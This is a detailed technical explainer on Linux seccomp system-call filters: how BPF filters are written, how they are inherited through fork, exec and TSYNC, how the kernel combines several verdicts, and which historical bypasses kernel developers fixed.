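# Linux seccomp filters: how they stack, pass to child processes and resist removal

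## System calls, processes and seccomp filters

Seccomp, short for secure computing, is a Linux kernel facility that lets a running program limit what it can ask the operating system to do. The program gives the kernel a filter, a small piece of code that the kernel then runs on each request, and the kernel acts on the result. The program cannot remove the filter, and every program it starts inherits it. *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) names web browsers, service managers and container runtimes (software that starts programs in isolated environments) as typical users. *Seccomp* (Kerrisk, 2023), a set of course slides, lists Chrome, Firefox, OpenSSH, systemd and Docker among its users.

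### The system call

The kernel controls the hardware and everything that programs share, such as files, network connections and the list of running programs. The processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode, in which they can compute on their own memory and do little else. To open a file or start another program, a program has to make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. *syscalls*, a page in the standard manual for Linux programmers, describes the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel".

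Every system call has a number. On x86-64, the 64-bit architecture of most PCs and servers, a program puts this number in one register, a small storage slot inside the processor, and up to six arguments in six others. It then executes the `syscall` instruction. The processor switches to kernel mode, and the kernel looks the number up in a table, does the work and returns the result in a register. Other architectures use different registers and a different instruction, which *syscall(2)* in the Linux man-pages lists in two tables. System call numbers also differ between architectures, which causes problems for filters.

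Programmers seldom write these instructions. They call functions in the C library, which make the system calls for them, and a function's name does not always match that of the system call it makes. According to the Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, the library function `exit` makes the system call `exit_group`, and since version 2.26 of the GNU C library the function `open` has made the system call `openat`. A filter works on the call that reaches the kernel, so blocking only `open` still lets most programs open files. A few calls usually never reach the kernel. On many architectures, for example, a program reads the clock through code that the kernel places in the program's own memory, and filtering has no effect on it.

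### Processes, threads, fork and exec

A process is a running program together with its memory, its open files and an identifying number. It contains one or more threads, each of which executes the program's instructions separately. According to *pthreads(7)* in the Linux man-pages, the threads of one process run the same program and share its memory, but each has its own stack, which holds its local variables. The kernel attaches a filter to an individual thread, so a program with several threads has to request that the filter cover all of them.

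Linux splits the job of starting a program into two steps. Fork creates a child process as a copy of its parent, and exec replaces the program that a process is running. Suppose that a developer types the name of a build tool into a shell, the program that reads typed commands, and that the build tool in turn needs a compiler:

1. The shell forks. Two processes now run the shell program, with separate memories whose contents are the same at that moment. The kernel returns the child's process number to the parent and 0 to the child, so each copy can tell which one it is.
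2. The child calls exec with the name of the build tool. The kernel discards the shell program from that process and loads the build tool in its place, with what the Linux man-pages' *execve(2)* (2026) describe as a newly initialised stack, heap and data. The process keeps its number.
3. The build tool works out which source files have changed, and forks. Its child calls exec with the name of the compiler.

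Three processes now exist, each the child of the one before, and the first two typically wait for the compiler to finish. A child also receives copies of its parent's file descriptors, the small numbers a process uses to refer to its open files and connections. *fork(2)* in the Linux man-pages adds that the child starts with a single thread, the one that called fork, even if the parent had several.

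Between fork and exec, the child still runs its parent's code. The parent can therefore restrict the next program by having the child install a filter on itself before calling exec. The build tool could confine the compiler this way and remain unconfined itself. Kerrisk describes a filter as a "declaration that we don't trust subsequently executed code".

### From strict mode to filters

Andrea Arcangeli wrote the first version of seccomp to run untrusted number-crunching code, and it entered Linux 2.6.12 in 2005. It had no filters, only a single setting now known as strict mode. A thread in strict mode can read from and write to files that are already open, return from a signal handler (code that runs when the kernel interrupts a program with a signal) and exit. If it makes any other system call, the kernel kills it. The kernel would kill the compiler in the example when it tried to open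 its first source file, unless all its files were already open.

In 2007 the developers moved the switch for strict mode from a special file to `prctl`, a system call for changing a process's settings. They also added a `prctl` operation to report the current mode. It returned 0 to a program outside strict mode, but the kernel killed any program that called it in strict mode, because `prctl` was not one of the permitted calls. Kerrisk cites this as proof that kernel developers have a sense of humour. Few people seem to have run into the problem. In a note on a 2009 repair to seccomp, kept in the Linux kernel's source history, Linus Torvalds wrote that he did not know whether anybody actually used the feature.

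Will Drewry of Google made seccomp useful to ordinary software with a patch that let a process supply its own rules in place of the fixed list. The patch had reached its eighteenth version by April 2012 and appeared in Linux 3.5 that July. For the rules, Drewry reused the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), a small instruction set that dates from 1992 and originated with the network monitor `tcpdump`. BPF let the kernel pick out the few packets `tcpdump` needed by testing fields in each packet's header, and testing the fields of a system call is much the same task. In his commit message, Drewry argued that programs had long been passing BPF code to the kernel, that developers knew how to make it fast, and that its limited access to data ruled out a class of attack.

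Later kernel versions added features without changing the design. Linux 3.17 (2014) added a dedicated system call, `seccomp()`, which can apply one filter to all threads of a process at once. Linux 4.14 (2017) added logging and a way to kill a whole process. Linux 5.0 (March 2019) added user notification, which lets a filter pass a call to another process for a decision.

### What a filter receives

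When a thread with a filter makes a system call, the kernel fills in a record of 64 bytes and runs the filter on it. If the compiler on an x86-64 machine opens the file `main.c`, the record looks like this:

| Field | Size | Content in this case |
|---|---|---|
| System call number | 32 bits | 257, the number of `openat` |
| Architecture | 32 bits | The code for x86-64 |
| Instruction pointer | 64 bits | The address of the instruction that made the call |
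| Arguments | Six of 64 bits each | A directory, the address of the text "main.c", flags for reading or writing, and values that this call does not use |

The filter can read the record and cannot change it, so it has no means of turning one call into another.

The second argument shows the main limit of seccomp filters. The record holds the address where the file's name begins (a pointer), not the name itself, and BPF has no instruction for reading the memory at that address. A filter can therefore stop the compiler from opening files for writing, because the flags are a plain number, but it cannot allow access to the project's directory while refusing access to the developer's private keys. The kernel developers regard this limit as a protection. If filters could check the name, another thread could change it after the check and before the kernel used it.

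Filters can also mishandle plain numeric arguments. Many system calls take a 32-bit number in a 64-bit register, and the kernel ignores the upper half, but the filter receives all 64 bits. If a filter refuses the value 1 by comparing all 64 bits, a hostile program can set bits in the upper half so that the comparison fails, and the kernel will still treat the argument as 1.

The instruction pointer is less useful. A filter can use it to allow a system call from one region of the program's memory and refuse it from another, but a program that can still rearrange its memory can defeat such a rule. According to the Linux man-pages, it is probably wise to also restrict the calls that rearrange memory.

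### A small filter

The version of BPF that seccomp uses has two 32-bit registers and a small scratch area. Most operations use the first register, the accumulator, and the second is an index register. A filter's instructions can load or store a value, do arithmetic on it, compare it and jump, or return a verdict. Jumps only go forward, so a filter cannot loop, and the kernel can establish before installing it that it will finish. A filter can have at most 4,096 instructions. The kernel does not preserve the contents of the registers or scratch area between runs, so a filter cannot count earlier calls. It cannot, for example, let the build tool start ten compilers and refuse the eleventh.

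At a conference in 2015, Kerrisk (2015), in *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface*, went through a filter of seven instructions that kills any process that calls `open`. The following filter has the same shape. It stops the compiler from creating a socket, the endpoint that a program needs for a new network connection, and allows everything else:

```
0  load the architecture
1  if it is not x86-64, go to 6
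2  load the system call number
3  if it is 41 (socket), go to 5
4  return ALLOW
5  return ERROR "permission denied"
6  return KILL PROCESS
```

When the compiler opens `main.c`, the kernel runs instructions 0 to 4 and allows the call. When the compiler tries to create a socket, instruction 3 jumps to instruction 5, and the compiler receives an error, as it would if the user lacked permission.

The bug that prompted Torvalds's remark shows why the first two instructions are there. An x86-64 processor also accepts system calls in the older 32-bit convention, which has its own numbering, and a 64-bit program can switch to it at any moment. Number 15 in the 64-bit table returns from a signal handler, which strict mode permits, but number 15 in the 32-bit table changes a file's permissions. Roland McGrath found that the kernel was looking in the wrong table, and wrote a short program that made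 its current directory writable by everyone from inside strict mode. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* names failure to check the architecture as the biggest pitfall in writing filters.

Even with the check, a program can bypass this filter on a kernel that supports x32. This third convention reports the same architecture code as x86-64 and marks its calls by setting one extra bit in the number. If a program sets that bit, instruction 3 no longer recognises the number 41. The example filter in the Linux man-pages has an eighth instruction that rejects any number in the x32 range.

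Gaps like this are typical of filters that list forbidden calls. Kerrisk notes that a later version of his example, which blocks both `open` and `openat`, still allows two other calls that open files. Such a filter will also allow any new system calls that later kernels add. It is safer to list the calls a program needs and refuse the rest, as most serious filters do, but whoever writes the filter must then know which calls those are.

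### The verdicts

A filter returns a 32-bit value. The upper half holds the verdict and the lower half can carry a small number along with it, such as the error code in the example. These are the possible verdicts, with the kernel's names for them:

| Verdict | Kernel's name | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | `SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW` | The kernel executes the call. |
| Log | `SECCOMP_RET_LOG` | The kernel records the call and then executes it. |
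| Trace | `SECCOMP_RET_TRACE` | The kernel alerts a tracer, such as a debugger, which can skip or change the call. |
| Notify | `SECCOMP_RET_USER_NOTIF` | The kernel holds the call while a supervisor process decides the response. |
| Error | `SECCOMP_RET_ERRNO` | The kernel skips the call and returns the filter's error code. |
| Trap | `SECCOMP_RET_TRAP` | The kernel skips the call and sends the thread a signal, which the program can handle. |
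| Kill (thread) | `SECCOMP_RET_KILL_THREAD` | The kernel ends the thread that made the call. |
| Kill (process) | `SECCOMP_RET_KILL_PROCESS` | The kernel ends the process with all its threads. |

If a filter returns trace or notify and no tracer or listener is attached, the call fails with ENOSYS, the error that normally means the kernel has no such call. Since Linux 4.14, the kernel has killed the process if a filter returns an unrecognised value. Killing a single thread is rarely a good idea, because the surviving threads may depend on work that the killed thread left unfinished.

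The official sources disagree about the trace action. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel does not run the filter again after the tracer acts, so a tracer could escape the filter by replacing a harmless call with a forbidden one. The Linux man-pages limit this risk to kernels before 4.8. The warning still matters for software that has to run on those older kernels.

### Why filtering "isn't a sandbox"

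A sandbox is an environment that keeps a program from doing harm outside it. In the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel developers describe system call filtering as a tool for people who build sandboxes, and write that it "isn't a sandbox" itself. Its narrower purpose, as they see it, is to reduce the amount of kernel code that a program can reach. Kerrisk counts about 400 system calls, most of which any given program never uses, and each leads to kernel code that may contain a bug. An attacker who has taken over the compiler could use such a bug to take over the machine. A filter limits the attacker to the kernel code behind the calls it allows.

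The calls the filter still allows can do plenty of damage. A compiler has to open, read and write files, and a filter that permits this also lets it read the developer's private keys and overwrite any document the developer could. The socket filter also doesn't cut the compiler off from the network if the build tool had a connection open when it forked. The compiler may well have inherited a copy of that connection's descriptor, in which case it can send data over the connection with an ordinary `write`.

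The developers refer sandbox builders to other mechanisms, such as Linux Security Modules, for rules about what a program may do with particular files or data. These kernel components check access to an object, such as a file, after the kernel has identified it, so they do not depend on a pointer that the program controls. One of them, Landlock, has been available since Linux 5.13 in 2021 and lets an ordinary program give up access to parts of the file system. The developers also warn that filters on arguments "could be construed, incorrectly, as a more complete sandboxing solution".

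## How filters pass to threads, child processes and new programs

The build tool can confine the compiler because a child process inherits its parent's filters and keeps them when it loads a new program. Most of the code for this is in the kernel source file `kernel/seccomp.c`, which has about 2,500 lines, and it relies on one simple data structure.

### The filter tree

The kernel keeps a record for every thread, with a pointer to the thread's newest filter. Each filter also has a record, which holds the BPF program, reference counts, and a pointer called `prev` to the filter that was the thread's newest before this one. In the oldest filter, `prev` is empty. To find every filter that applies to a thread, the kernel starts at the newest and follows `prev` until it reaches the end. These filters make up the thread's filter chain.

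When a thread installs a filter, the kernel copies the instructions out of the program's memory and checks them. It then sets the new filter's `prev` to the thread's most recent filter and points the thread at the new one, leaving the older filters unchanged. According to a comment in the Linux kernel source, nothing should modify a filter once it is attached to a thread, except to update its reference count. Several processes can therefore share a filter, and none of them can change it for the others.

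Fork uses this sharing to avoid copying filters. The kernel gives the child the same pointer as the parent and adds one to the reference count of the filter it points to. If the build tool starts a thousand compilers, they all use the same filters in kernel memory. When processes that share a filter later install their own, the chains branch and the filters form a tree.

Suppose that the build tool installs filter A and then filter B, and forks. The child installs filter C and calls exec to become the compiler. Afterwards the build tool installs filter D. The tree now looks like this, with each arrow showing a pointer:

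```
              A
              ^
              |
              B
             ^ ^
            /   \
           C     D
           ^     ^
           |     |
    compiler     build tool
```

The compiler's chain is C, B, A, and the build tool's chain is D, B, A. The next table follows the chains and the reference counts through each step:

| Step | Build tool's chain | Child's chain | Count on A | Count on B | Count on C | Count on D |
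|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build tool installs A | A | | 1 | | | |
| Build tool installs B | B, A | | 1 | 1 | | |
| Build tool forks | B, A | B, A | 1 | 2 | | |
| Child installs C | B, A | C, B, A | 1 | 2 | 1 | |
| Build tool installs D | D, B, A | C, B, A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A filter's reference count is the number of threads that point directly to it, plus the number of filters that have it as their predecessor, plus one if it has a listener. The fork raises B's count but not A's, because B is still the only thing pointing to A.

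The kernel uses the counts to determine when it can free a filter's memory. When the compiler exits, the kernel lowers the count on C to zero and frees C. It then lowers the count on B from 2 to 1 and stops, because the build tool still uses B. If the build tool exits first, the kernel frees D in the same way, and the compiler keeps C, B and A. A process keeps its inherited filters after its parent exits because the chain links filters, not processes. A process can also create a child that the kernel lists as its sibling, and that child still inherits its creator's chain.

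### Inheritance is a snapshot

Filter D never applies to the compiler, because the child received the chain as it stood at the fork. After that, only the filters they already shared connect the two processes' chains. Pointers in the tree lead only towards older filters. The kernel can find A from B, but B holds no list of the filters and processes that depend on it, so the kernel cannot follow the tree down to the compiler to apply D there.

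The build tool also cannot place D on the compiler directly, because the `seccomp()` system call operates on the process that calls it, according to the Linux man-pages. If the build tool detects halfway through a job that the compiler should not have network access, it can kill the compiler and start a new one under a stricter chain. It can tighten the running compiler's chain only by taking control of the compiler with a debugger and making it call `seccomp()` itself.

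Two children of the same parent can have different chains. A second compiler that the build tool starts after installing D inherits D, B, A, but not C, which belongs to the first compiler. An assembler that the first compiler starts inherits C, B, A. C never applies to the build tool, because a child's filters don't affect its parent. A filter covers a whole family of processes only if the original process installs it before its first fork.

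Since a chain depends on the order of past events, it can be hard to tell which filters a running process has. Since Linux 4.4, a tracer can read them one at a time, numbered from 0 for the oldest. The tracer needs administrator rights and must not be running under seccomp itself.

### Filtering all threads at once

A new thread inherits its creator's chain just as a new process does. When a thread installs a filter, the filter does not apply to the other existing threads in the process. These threads share memory, so an attacker who takes over a filtered thread can overwrite data that an unfiltered thread depends on and get that thread to make the forbidden system calls. An unfiltered thread also produces unfiltered children, because fork copies the chain of the thread that called it.

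A program can avoid the problem by installing its filters before it starts any threads, but it can't always do this. Kees Cook, a kernel developer who then worked on security for Google's Chrome OS, wrote a feature for the other cases. In *seccomp: implement SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_TSYNC*, Cook (2014) explained that code linked into a large program may start threads early on. The program could begin with a permissive filter, but restricting those threads further was then difficult.

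With the TSYNC flag (short for thread synchronisation), a thread installs a filter on itself and on all other threads of its process in one call:

1. The kernel takes a lock that all threads of the process share, so that none of them can install a filter in the meantime.
2. It tests every other thread that has not exited. A thread passes if it is not under seccomp at all (strict mode counts as seccomp), or if its newest filter is somewhere on the caller's chain. The kernel's code calls this being an ancestor.
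3. If a thread fails the test, the kernel installs nothing and returns that thread's ID.
4. If all threads pass, the kernel adds the new filter to the caller's chain and points every other thread at it.

The ancestor test ensures that no thread loses a filter when the kernel replaces the other threads' chains in step 4. Each filter has exactly one predecessor, which never changes, so if a thread's newest filter is on the caller's chain, all its older filters are too. The thread's chain is therefore the older part of the caller's chain, and moving the thread to the caller's new filter can only add filters.

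Suppose that the build tool's main thread has the chain B, A and installs D with TSYNC. The outcome depends on what the other thread has done:

| Other thread's history | Its chain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A library started it before A | None | Its chain becomes D, B, A |
| The main thread started it between A and B | A | Its chain becomes D, B, A |
| The main thread started it after B | B, A | Its chain becomes D, B, A |
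| It started after A and installed its own filter E | E, A | The call fails |
| It started after A and installed its own copy of B | Copy of B, A | The call fails |
| It entered strict mode | None | The call fails |

In the fourth case, E is not on the main thread's chain, so if the kernel moved the other thread to D, that thread would no longer be subject to E. In the fifth case, the move would not remove any restriction in practice, but the call still fails. The kernel compares the filters' addresses, not their instructions, so it treats two installations of the same program as different filters.

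In May 2014 Andy Lutomirski, another kernel developer, asked Cook on the Linux kernel mailing list (LKML) whether the call should add the new filter to every thread regardless of its existing chain, or fail if any thread's chain had diverged. Lutomirski thought either would be safe. Cook chose failure, to avoid risking "replacing a filter out from under a thread". Failure also suits the data structure, because a filter can have only one predecessor, so D cannot sit on top of both B and E. To extend diverged chains, the kernel would have to make a separate copy of D for each.

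Cook also wanted a program to be able to wait for a diverged thread to finish and then try again, which might be necessary when a third-party library controls the thread. The draft under discussion had a separate operation for this, which synchronised the threads without adding a filter. The finished version synchronises only when it installs a filter, but a failed call leaves no filter behind, so the program can repeat it. Until a change in 2024, waiting did not always help. If a process's main thread installed its own filter and exited while other threads kept running, the kernel kept checking the exited thread's filter chain, so TSYNC could never succeed. The kernel now releases a thread's filters as soon as the thread exits.

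When a thread has diverged, TSYNC fails and returns that thread's ID, a positive number, instead of the -1 that most system calls return on error. A program that checks only for -1 will treat the failure as success and continue without the new filter, even on the thread that made the call. An additional flag makes the kernel return an ordinary error instead of the ID.

### How fork avoids missing a filter

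TSYNC complicated fork because it let another thread change the forking thread's filter chain at any moment. Before TSYNC, a thread's chain could change only when the thread itself installed a filter, which it could not do during a fork.

Fork takes many steps, including copying the parent's memory layout and its table of file descriptors. One thread of the build tool could be forking while a second thread installs D with TSYNC. If the kernel copied the chain at the start of the fork, the child could start with B, A after its parent had moved to D, B, A. It would be worse if the first thread were creating another thread instead of a process, because TSYNC would report that all threads had D, and then a thread without it would appear.

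Cook's *seccomp: introduce writer locking* solved this by moving the copy to a late stage of the fork. The kernel now leaves the child's filter pointer empty at first. The function `copy_seccomp`, in `kernel/fork.c`, fills it in shortly before the child becomes visible to the rest of the system. The kernel holds the same lock for this as it does for installing a filter, so the two operations cannot overlap. If the installation comes first, the child gets D. If the copy comes first, a child process gets B, A, which was its parent's chain at that moment. A new thread would also start with B, A, but the kernel adds it to the process's list of threads before releasing the lock, so TSYNC then finds it there and moves it to D.

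`copy_seccomp` also updates the child's no_new_privs flag and the marker that makes the kernel check for seccomp when a thread enters a system call, because these too may have changed since the fork began. If the parent received its first filter during the fork and the child lacked this marker, the kernel would never run the child's filter chain.

System calls do not wait for the lock. The kernel changes a thread's filter pointer in a single step, so a system call made at the same time runs entirely under either the old chain or the new one.

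The copy later had to move again. An automated testing tool, syzbot, found that the kernel sometimes failed to free filters, and Kuniyuki Iwashima (2022) traced the cause in *seccomp: Move copy_seccomp() to no failure path*. If a signal killed the parent late in a fork, the kernel abandoned the half-made child without lowering the count it had already raised on the newest filter. Iwashima reproduced the fault with a process that forked twice, where the first child's exit killed the parent during the second fork. The fix runs `copy_seccomp` after the last point at which a fork can fail. The bug wasted memory but did not weaken any filter, because a count that is too high only keeps a filter for too long. If the count were too low, the kernel could free a filter while a process still depended on it.

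### Exec keeps the chain

When the child calls exec to become the compiler, the kernel discards the program that installed C, along with its memory. The chain survives because the kernel keeps the filters and the pointer to them in its own memory, and exec leaves them in place. A program can mark a file descriptor so that the kernel closes it at exec, but there is no such option for a filter.

A filter that a process installs for the next program must allow exec, or that program can't start. C cannot allow the exec that starts the compiler and refuse all later ones, because a filter keeps no record of earlier calls. The compiler can therefore call exec too, unless it installs a further filter on itself that blocks the call. Filters A, B and C will still apply to any program it starts this way, which limits what an attacker could gain.

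When a thread calls exec, every other thread in the process ends, and the new program runs under the calling thread's chain. If one thread of the build tool has no filter and calls exec, the new program has no filter either, however strict the other threads' chains were. This is another reason to use TSYNC when a program has already started threads.

### Who may install a filter

An ordinary program can install a filter without special rights, but it must first set the no_new_privs flag, which it can't later clear. A thread that hasn't set the flag needs the capability CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Capabilities are the separate powers into which Linux divides the authority of root, the administrator account, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN is one of the broadest. The thread needs it only within its own user namespace, a set of user accounts and powers that may be confined to a single container. If the thread meets neither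 condition, the kernel rejects the filter with the error EACCES.

A program needs permission to install a filter, even though a filter can only take abilities away from it. The rule exists because filters are inherited across exec, and exec can start a setuid program, which runs with its owner's privileges.

Some programs need more privileges than the user who starts them. The `passwd` command, for example, has to edit a system file to change an ordinary user's password. Its executable has the set-user-ID bit set, so when a user starts it, the kernel runs it with the rights of the file's owner, root. A process can therefore gain privileges through exec. If filters survived exec with no further restriction, an ordinary user could choose the filters under which a root program runs.

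The Linux man-pages describe an attack that this would make possible. It uses `setuid()`, the system call with which a process changes the user it runs as. Careful set-user-ID programs do the work that requires root, call `setuid()` to return to the ordinary user's identity, and only then do whatever the user asked for. The attack would go as follows:

1. The user's process installs a filter that allows everything except `setuid()`. For that call it returns the error verdict with error code 0.
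2. The process calls exec to start a set-user-ID program. The program runs as root, under the user's filter.
3. The program finishes its privileged work and calls `setuid()` to give up root. The kernel runs the filter, skips the call and returns the code from the filter. Since 0 is what `setuid()` returns when it succeeds, the program receives a report of success.
4. The program carries on in the belief that it has the user's limited rights. It is still root. If the user now asks it to write to a file, it can write to any file on the system.

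The attack in this example works because the filter blocks the system call that the program uses to drop its privileges. Blocking system calls is a filter's normal function, and the program has no bug. It makes the call at the right moment and may well check that it succeeded.

Other safety measures also depend on system calls. A set-user-ID program can call `access()` to check whether the user who started it may open a certain file, and a return value of 0 means yes. A filter that skips `access()` and returns 0 would make every check succeed, even for files the user may not open. Blocking a program's system calls is therefore certain to reduce the harm it can do only if the program has no more privileges than whoever chooses the restriction. A more privileged program may rely on some of those calls to prevent misuse of its privileges.

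The installation rule prevents this attack in two ways. Once a thread has set no_new_privs, exec still starts set-user-ID programs, but the kernel gives them no extra rights. The program in the attack above would run as the ordinary user from the beginning, so it would not matter that `setuid()` did nothing. Fork and exec both pass the flag on, and no process can clear it, so the protection applies wherever the filter does. A thread with CAP_SYS_ADMIN may install a filter without setting the flag, because it already has wide powers. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the requirement is meant to prevent filters from applying to child processes with greater privileges than the task that installed them.

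A set-user-ID program can still run under a filter installed by root. If root installs a filter without setting no_new_privs and then starts an ordinary user's session, set-user-ID programs in that session gain their usual privileges and run under the filter. Root has to make sure that the filter doesn't break them in a dangerous way.

TSYNC originally let some processes get around the no_new_privs requirement. The no_new_privs flag belongs to a thread, like the filter chain, and TSYNC passed it on only to threads that had no filter yet. Jann Horn's *seccomp: always propagate NO_NEW_PRIVS on tsync* described how a process could exploit this if root had already given it a permissive filter. The process started a throwaway thread, which set no_new_privs on itself alone, installed a new filter with TSYNC and exited. The remaining threads then had a filter of the user's choosing and could still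 gain privileges through exec, which is all that the `setuid()` attack requires. Since Horn's fix, TSYNC has passed the flag to every thread together with the filter.

A race between two threads could have created the same vulnerability. One thread might call exec on a set-user-ID program, and just after the kernel had decided to grant root's rights, another thread might use TSYNC to put a hostile filter on the first thread. The kernel prevents this with a second lock that both exec and TSYNC must take, so while one thread is in the middle of an exec, TSYNC calls from the process's other threads wait.

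## How several filters produce one verdict

When a compiler with the filter chain C, B, A opens a file, the kernel runs all three filters on that system call. They may return three different verdicts, and the kernel acts on the most restrictive. It finds this verdict with the function `seccomp_run_filters` in `kernel/seccomp.c`.

### The loop

The kernel fills in the record of the call once, and every filter in the chain receives the same record. Leaving out a safety check and a cache, the function in the Linux kernel source then works like this:

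```
result = ALLOW
for each filter f, from the newest to the oldest:
    value = run f on the record
    if action(value) < action(result):
        result = value
        match = f
return result
```

Here `action` keeps only the upper half of the value, which holds the verdict. The kernel's developers gave more restrictive verdicts lower numbers, so the kernel only has to keep the lowest value it finds.

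The variable `match` records which filter supplied the result. The kernel later uses it to find the right listener if the verdict is notify, and to check whether that filter was installed with logging enabled for its refusals.

The kernel runs every filter, even if the newest one returns kill. According to Kerrisk's manual page for `seccomp()`, this keeps the code simple and makes the usual case very slightly faster, because the kernel doesn't have to check for a rare event after each filter. The extra runs can't do harm, because a filter can only read the record and return a value.

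As a safety check, if a thread is in filter mode but the kernel finds no filter on it, which should never happen, the kernel kills the process instead of allowing the system call.

### The verdicts as numbers

The table gives the values from the kernel's header file, which Andy Lutomirski quoted on LKML in June 2026. The last column shows each value as a signed 32-bit number, which is how the kernel compares them.

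| Verdict | Hexadecimal value | Signed decimal value |
|---|---|---|
| Kill (process) | `0x80000000` | −2,147,483,648 |
| Kill (thread) | `0x00000000` | 0 |
| Trap | `0x00030000` | 196,608 |
| Error | `0x00050000` | 327,680 |
| Notify | `0x7fc00000` | 2,143,289,344 |
| Trace | `0x7ff00000` | 2,146,435,072 |
| Log | `0x7ffc0000` | 2,147,221,504 |
| Allow | `0x7fff0000` | 2,147,418,112 |

The first entry looks out of place, and the reason is historical. Killing a thread was originally the most severe verdict and had the value 0. When Cook added a way to kill the whole process, the new verdict had to rank below 0, and programs already in use relied on the old values. In a signed number the highest bit marks a negative value, so `0x80000000` is the lowest number that 32 bits can hold. (The header's own comment on this point writes the number with one zero too few, which would make it positive.)

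With an unsigned comparison, the kill-process value, `0x80000000`, would be 2,147,483,648, higher than the value for allow. The loop starts from allow and replaces it only with a lower value, so the kernel would ignore a filter's kill-process result and run the call.

Allow is the highest value the upper half can hold in a signed number, so no verdict can have a higher value. The wide gaps between the other values leave room for new verdicts. Linux 5.0 added notify between error and trace without changing the existing numbers.

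The kernel also ranks values it does not recognise by number, and kills the process only if such a value is the lowest. A filter that returns notify on a kernel older than 5.0 can therefore get its process killed, unless another filter returns an error for the same call. Since Linux 4.14, a program can check whether the kernel supports a particular verdict before installing a filter that uses it.

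### Three filters that disagree

Suppose the build tool runs inside a container, and the compiler is subject to three filters that treat the `unshare` system call differently. A process uses `unshare` to move into new namespaces, which give it a separate view of resources such as the network or user accounts.

- The container runtime installed the outer filter, which refuses `unshare` with error 1, "operation not permitted". Lutomirski mentions that Docker's default filter also returns an error for this call.
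- The build tool installed the middle filter, which returns log.
- A script that starts the compiler installed the inner filter, which returns notify so that a supervisor can decide.

When the compiler calls `unshare`, the loop runs as follows:

| Step | Value returned | Lower than the result so far? | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | `0x7fff0000` (allow) |
| Inner filter | `0x7fc00000` | Yes | `0x7fc00000` (notify) |
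| Middle filter | `0x7ffc0000` | No | `0x7fc00000` (notify) |
| Outer filter | `0x00050001` | Yes | `0x00050001` (error 1) |

The kernel skips the call and the compiler receives error 1. The kernel does not tell the supervisor that the compiler tried to call `unshare`, because it contacts a supervisor only when notify is the final result. The middle filter does not cause a log entry either, because the kernel logs an error verdict only if the filter that supplied it was installed with a logging flag, and the outer filter supplied this one.

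If the outer filter allowed `unshare`, the result would be notify. The supervisor could then let the call run without a log entry, even though the middle filter had returned log. A developer who adds a logging filter to find out which calls a program makes can therefore miss some if other filters also apply.

### Ties

Two filters often refuse the same call with different error numbers. For example, the outer filter might return error 1 (EPERM) for `unshare` while the inner filter returns error 38 (ENOSYS). The full return values are `0x00050001` and `0x00050026`.

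1. The result starts as allow.
2. The kernel runs the inner filter. Its action, `0x00050000`, is lower than allow, so the result becomes `0x00050026`.
3. The kernel runs the outer filter. Its action is also `0x00050000`, which is equal to the current action and not lower, so the result does not change.

The compiler receives error 38. The kernel runs the newest filter first and replaces its value only if a filter that runs afterwards returns a strictly lower one, so the newest filter wins any tie. If the code used "lower than or equal to", the oldest filter would win. If the code did not mask out the lower half of each value before comparing, the kernel would return the smaller error number, in this case the outer filter's 1. According to the Linux kernel documentation, when filters tie on any verdict, the number that accompanies it comes from the most recently installed filter.

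The error number can affect what a program does next, since many programs try an older system call after ENOSYS but give up after "operation not permitted". The inner filter can also return error 0, as in the `setuid()` attack, and the program would then continue as if it had moved into new namespaces. An inner filter can hide an outer filter's refusal, but it cannot make the call run.

### Why the permitted set can only shrink

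Let *c* be a system call as the record describes it: its number, architecture, instruction pointer and six arguments. Let *f*₁(*c*), …, *f*ₙ(*c*) be the actions that the *n* filters in a chain return for that call. The loop computes

*V*(*c*) = min(*f*₁(*c*), …, *f*ₙ(*c*)).

*V* is the pointwise minimum of the filters, meaning that it takes the lowest value separately for each call. A filter permits a call if it returns allow or log, the two verdicts that let the kernel execute the call without consulting another process. These are the two highest values, so a filter permits *c* exactly when its action is at least `0x7ffc0000`, the value of log. Let *P*ᵢ be the set of calls that filter *i* permits, and *P* the set that the chain permits.

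1. The lowest number in a list is at least `0x7ffc0000` exactly when every number in the list is. The chain therefore permits a call exactly when every filter permits it, so *P* is the intersection of *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ.
2. If a process adds a filter that permits the set *Q*, the new permitted set is the intersection of *P* and *Q*. Every call in it was already in *P*, so the new filter cannot have enlarged the set.
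3. The lowest number in a list is the same in whatever order one reads the list. The order of installation therefore has no effect on the chain's verdict. It matters only in ties, where it determines which filter's error number, message or listener the kernel uses.

A small example shows what this means for someone writing a filter:

| Call | Outer filter | Inner filter | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
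| `read` | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| `openat` | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| `socket` | Permits | Refuses | Refuses |
| `unshare` | Refuses | Permits | Refuses |

The inner filter's "allow" for `unshare` has no effect, because one filter's allow cannot stop another filter in the chain from blocking the call. Installing the same filter twice does not change which calls are permitted either, although it uses extra time and memory.

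The same argument works with notify as the threshold. Only calls with a verdict of notify or higher could still run, and some of them need a supervisor or tracer to agree. A new filter cannot add calls to this set, but it can change who decides. If an outer filter returns trace for a call and a new inner filter returns notify, the kernel consults the supervisor instead of the tracer because notify is the lower value.

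The proof requires every filter to return one of the eight defined verdicts. Two undefined values, `0x7ffd0000` and `0x7ffe0000`, lie between log and allow. If the only filter on a thread returns one of them, the kernel kills the process. Adding a second filter that returns log for the same call would let the call run, because log is lower and wins. A competently written filter has no reason to return these values, so this is more a curiosity than a practical danger.

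### The assumption behind the proof

The proof is about the call in the record, so it protects the system only if the kernel then executes that same call. Wang (2026), in *[PATCH v5 5/7] seccomp*, a proposed change to the kernel, states that taking the most restrictive verdict relies on this assumption.

For an ordinary call, other threads in the process cannot change the system call number or arguments while the filters run, because the record the filters read contains the calling thread's register values and each thread has its own registers. Other threads can change memory that an argument points to, but no filter has checked that memory.

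A tracer can change a system call's number and arguments, so since Linux 4.8 the kernel fills in a new record after the tracer has acted and runs the whole chain of filters again, starting with the newest. If the result is trace a second time, the kernel executes the call without notifying the tracer again, to avoid an endless loop. If the tracer has changed a harmless call into `unshare`, the container's filter refuses it on this second run.

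The assumption would fail if a supervisor could rewrite a held call and the kernel did not rerun the filters. Wang's patch addresses this problem.

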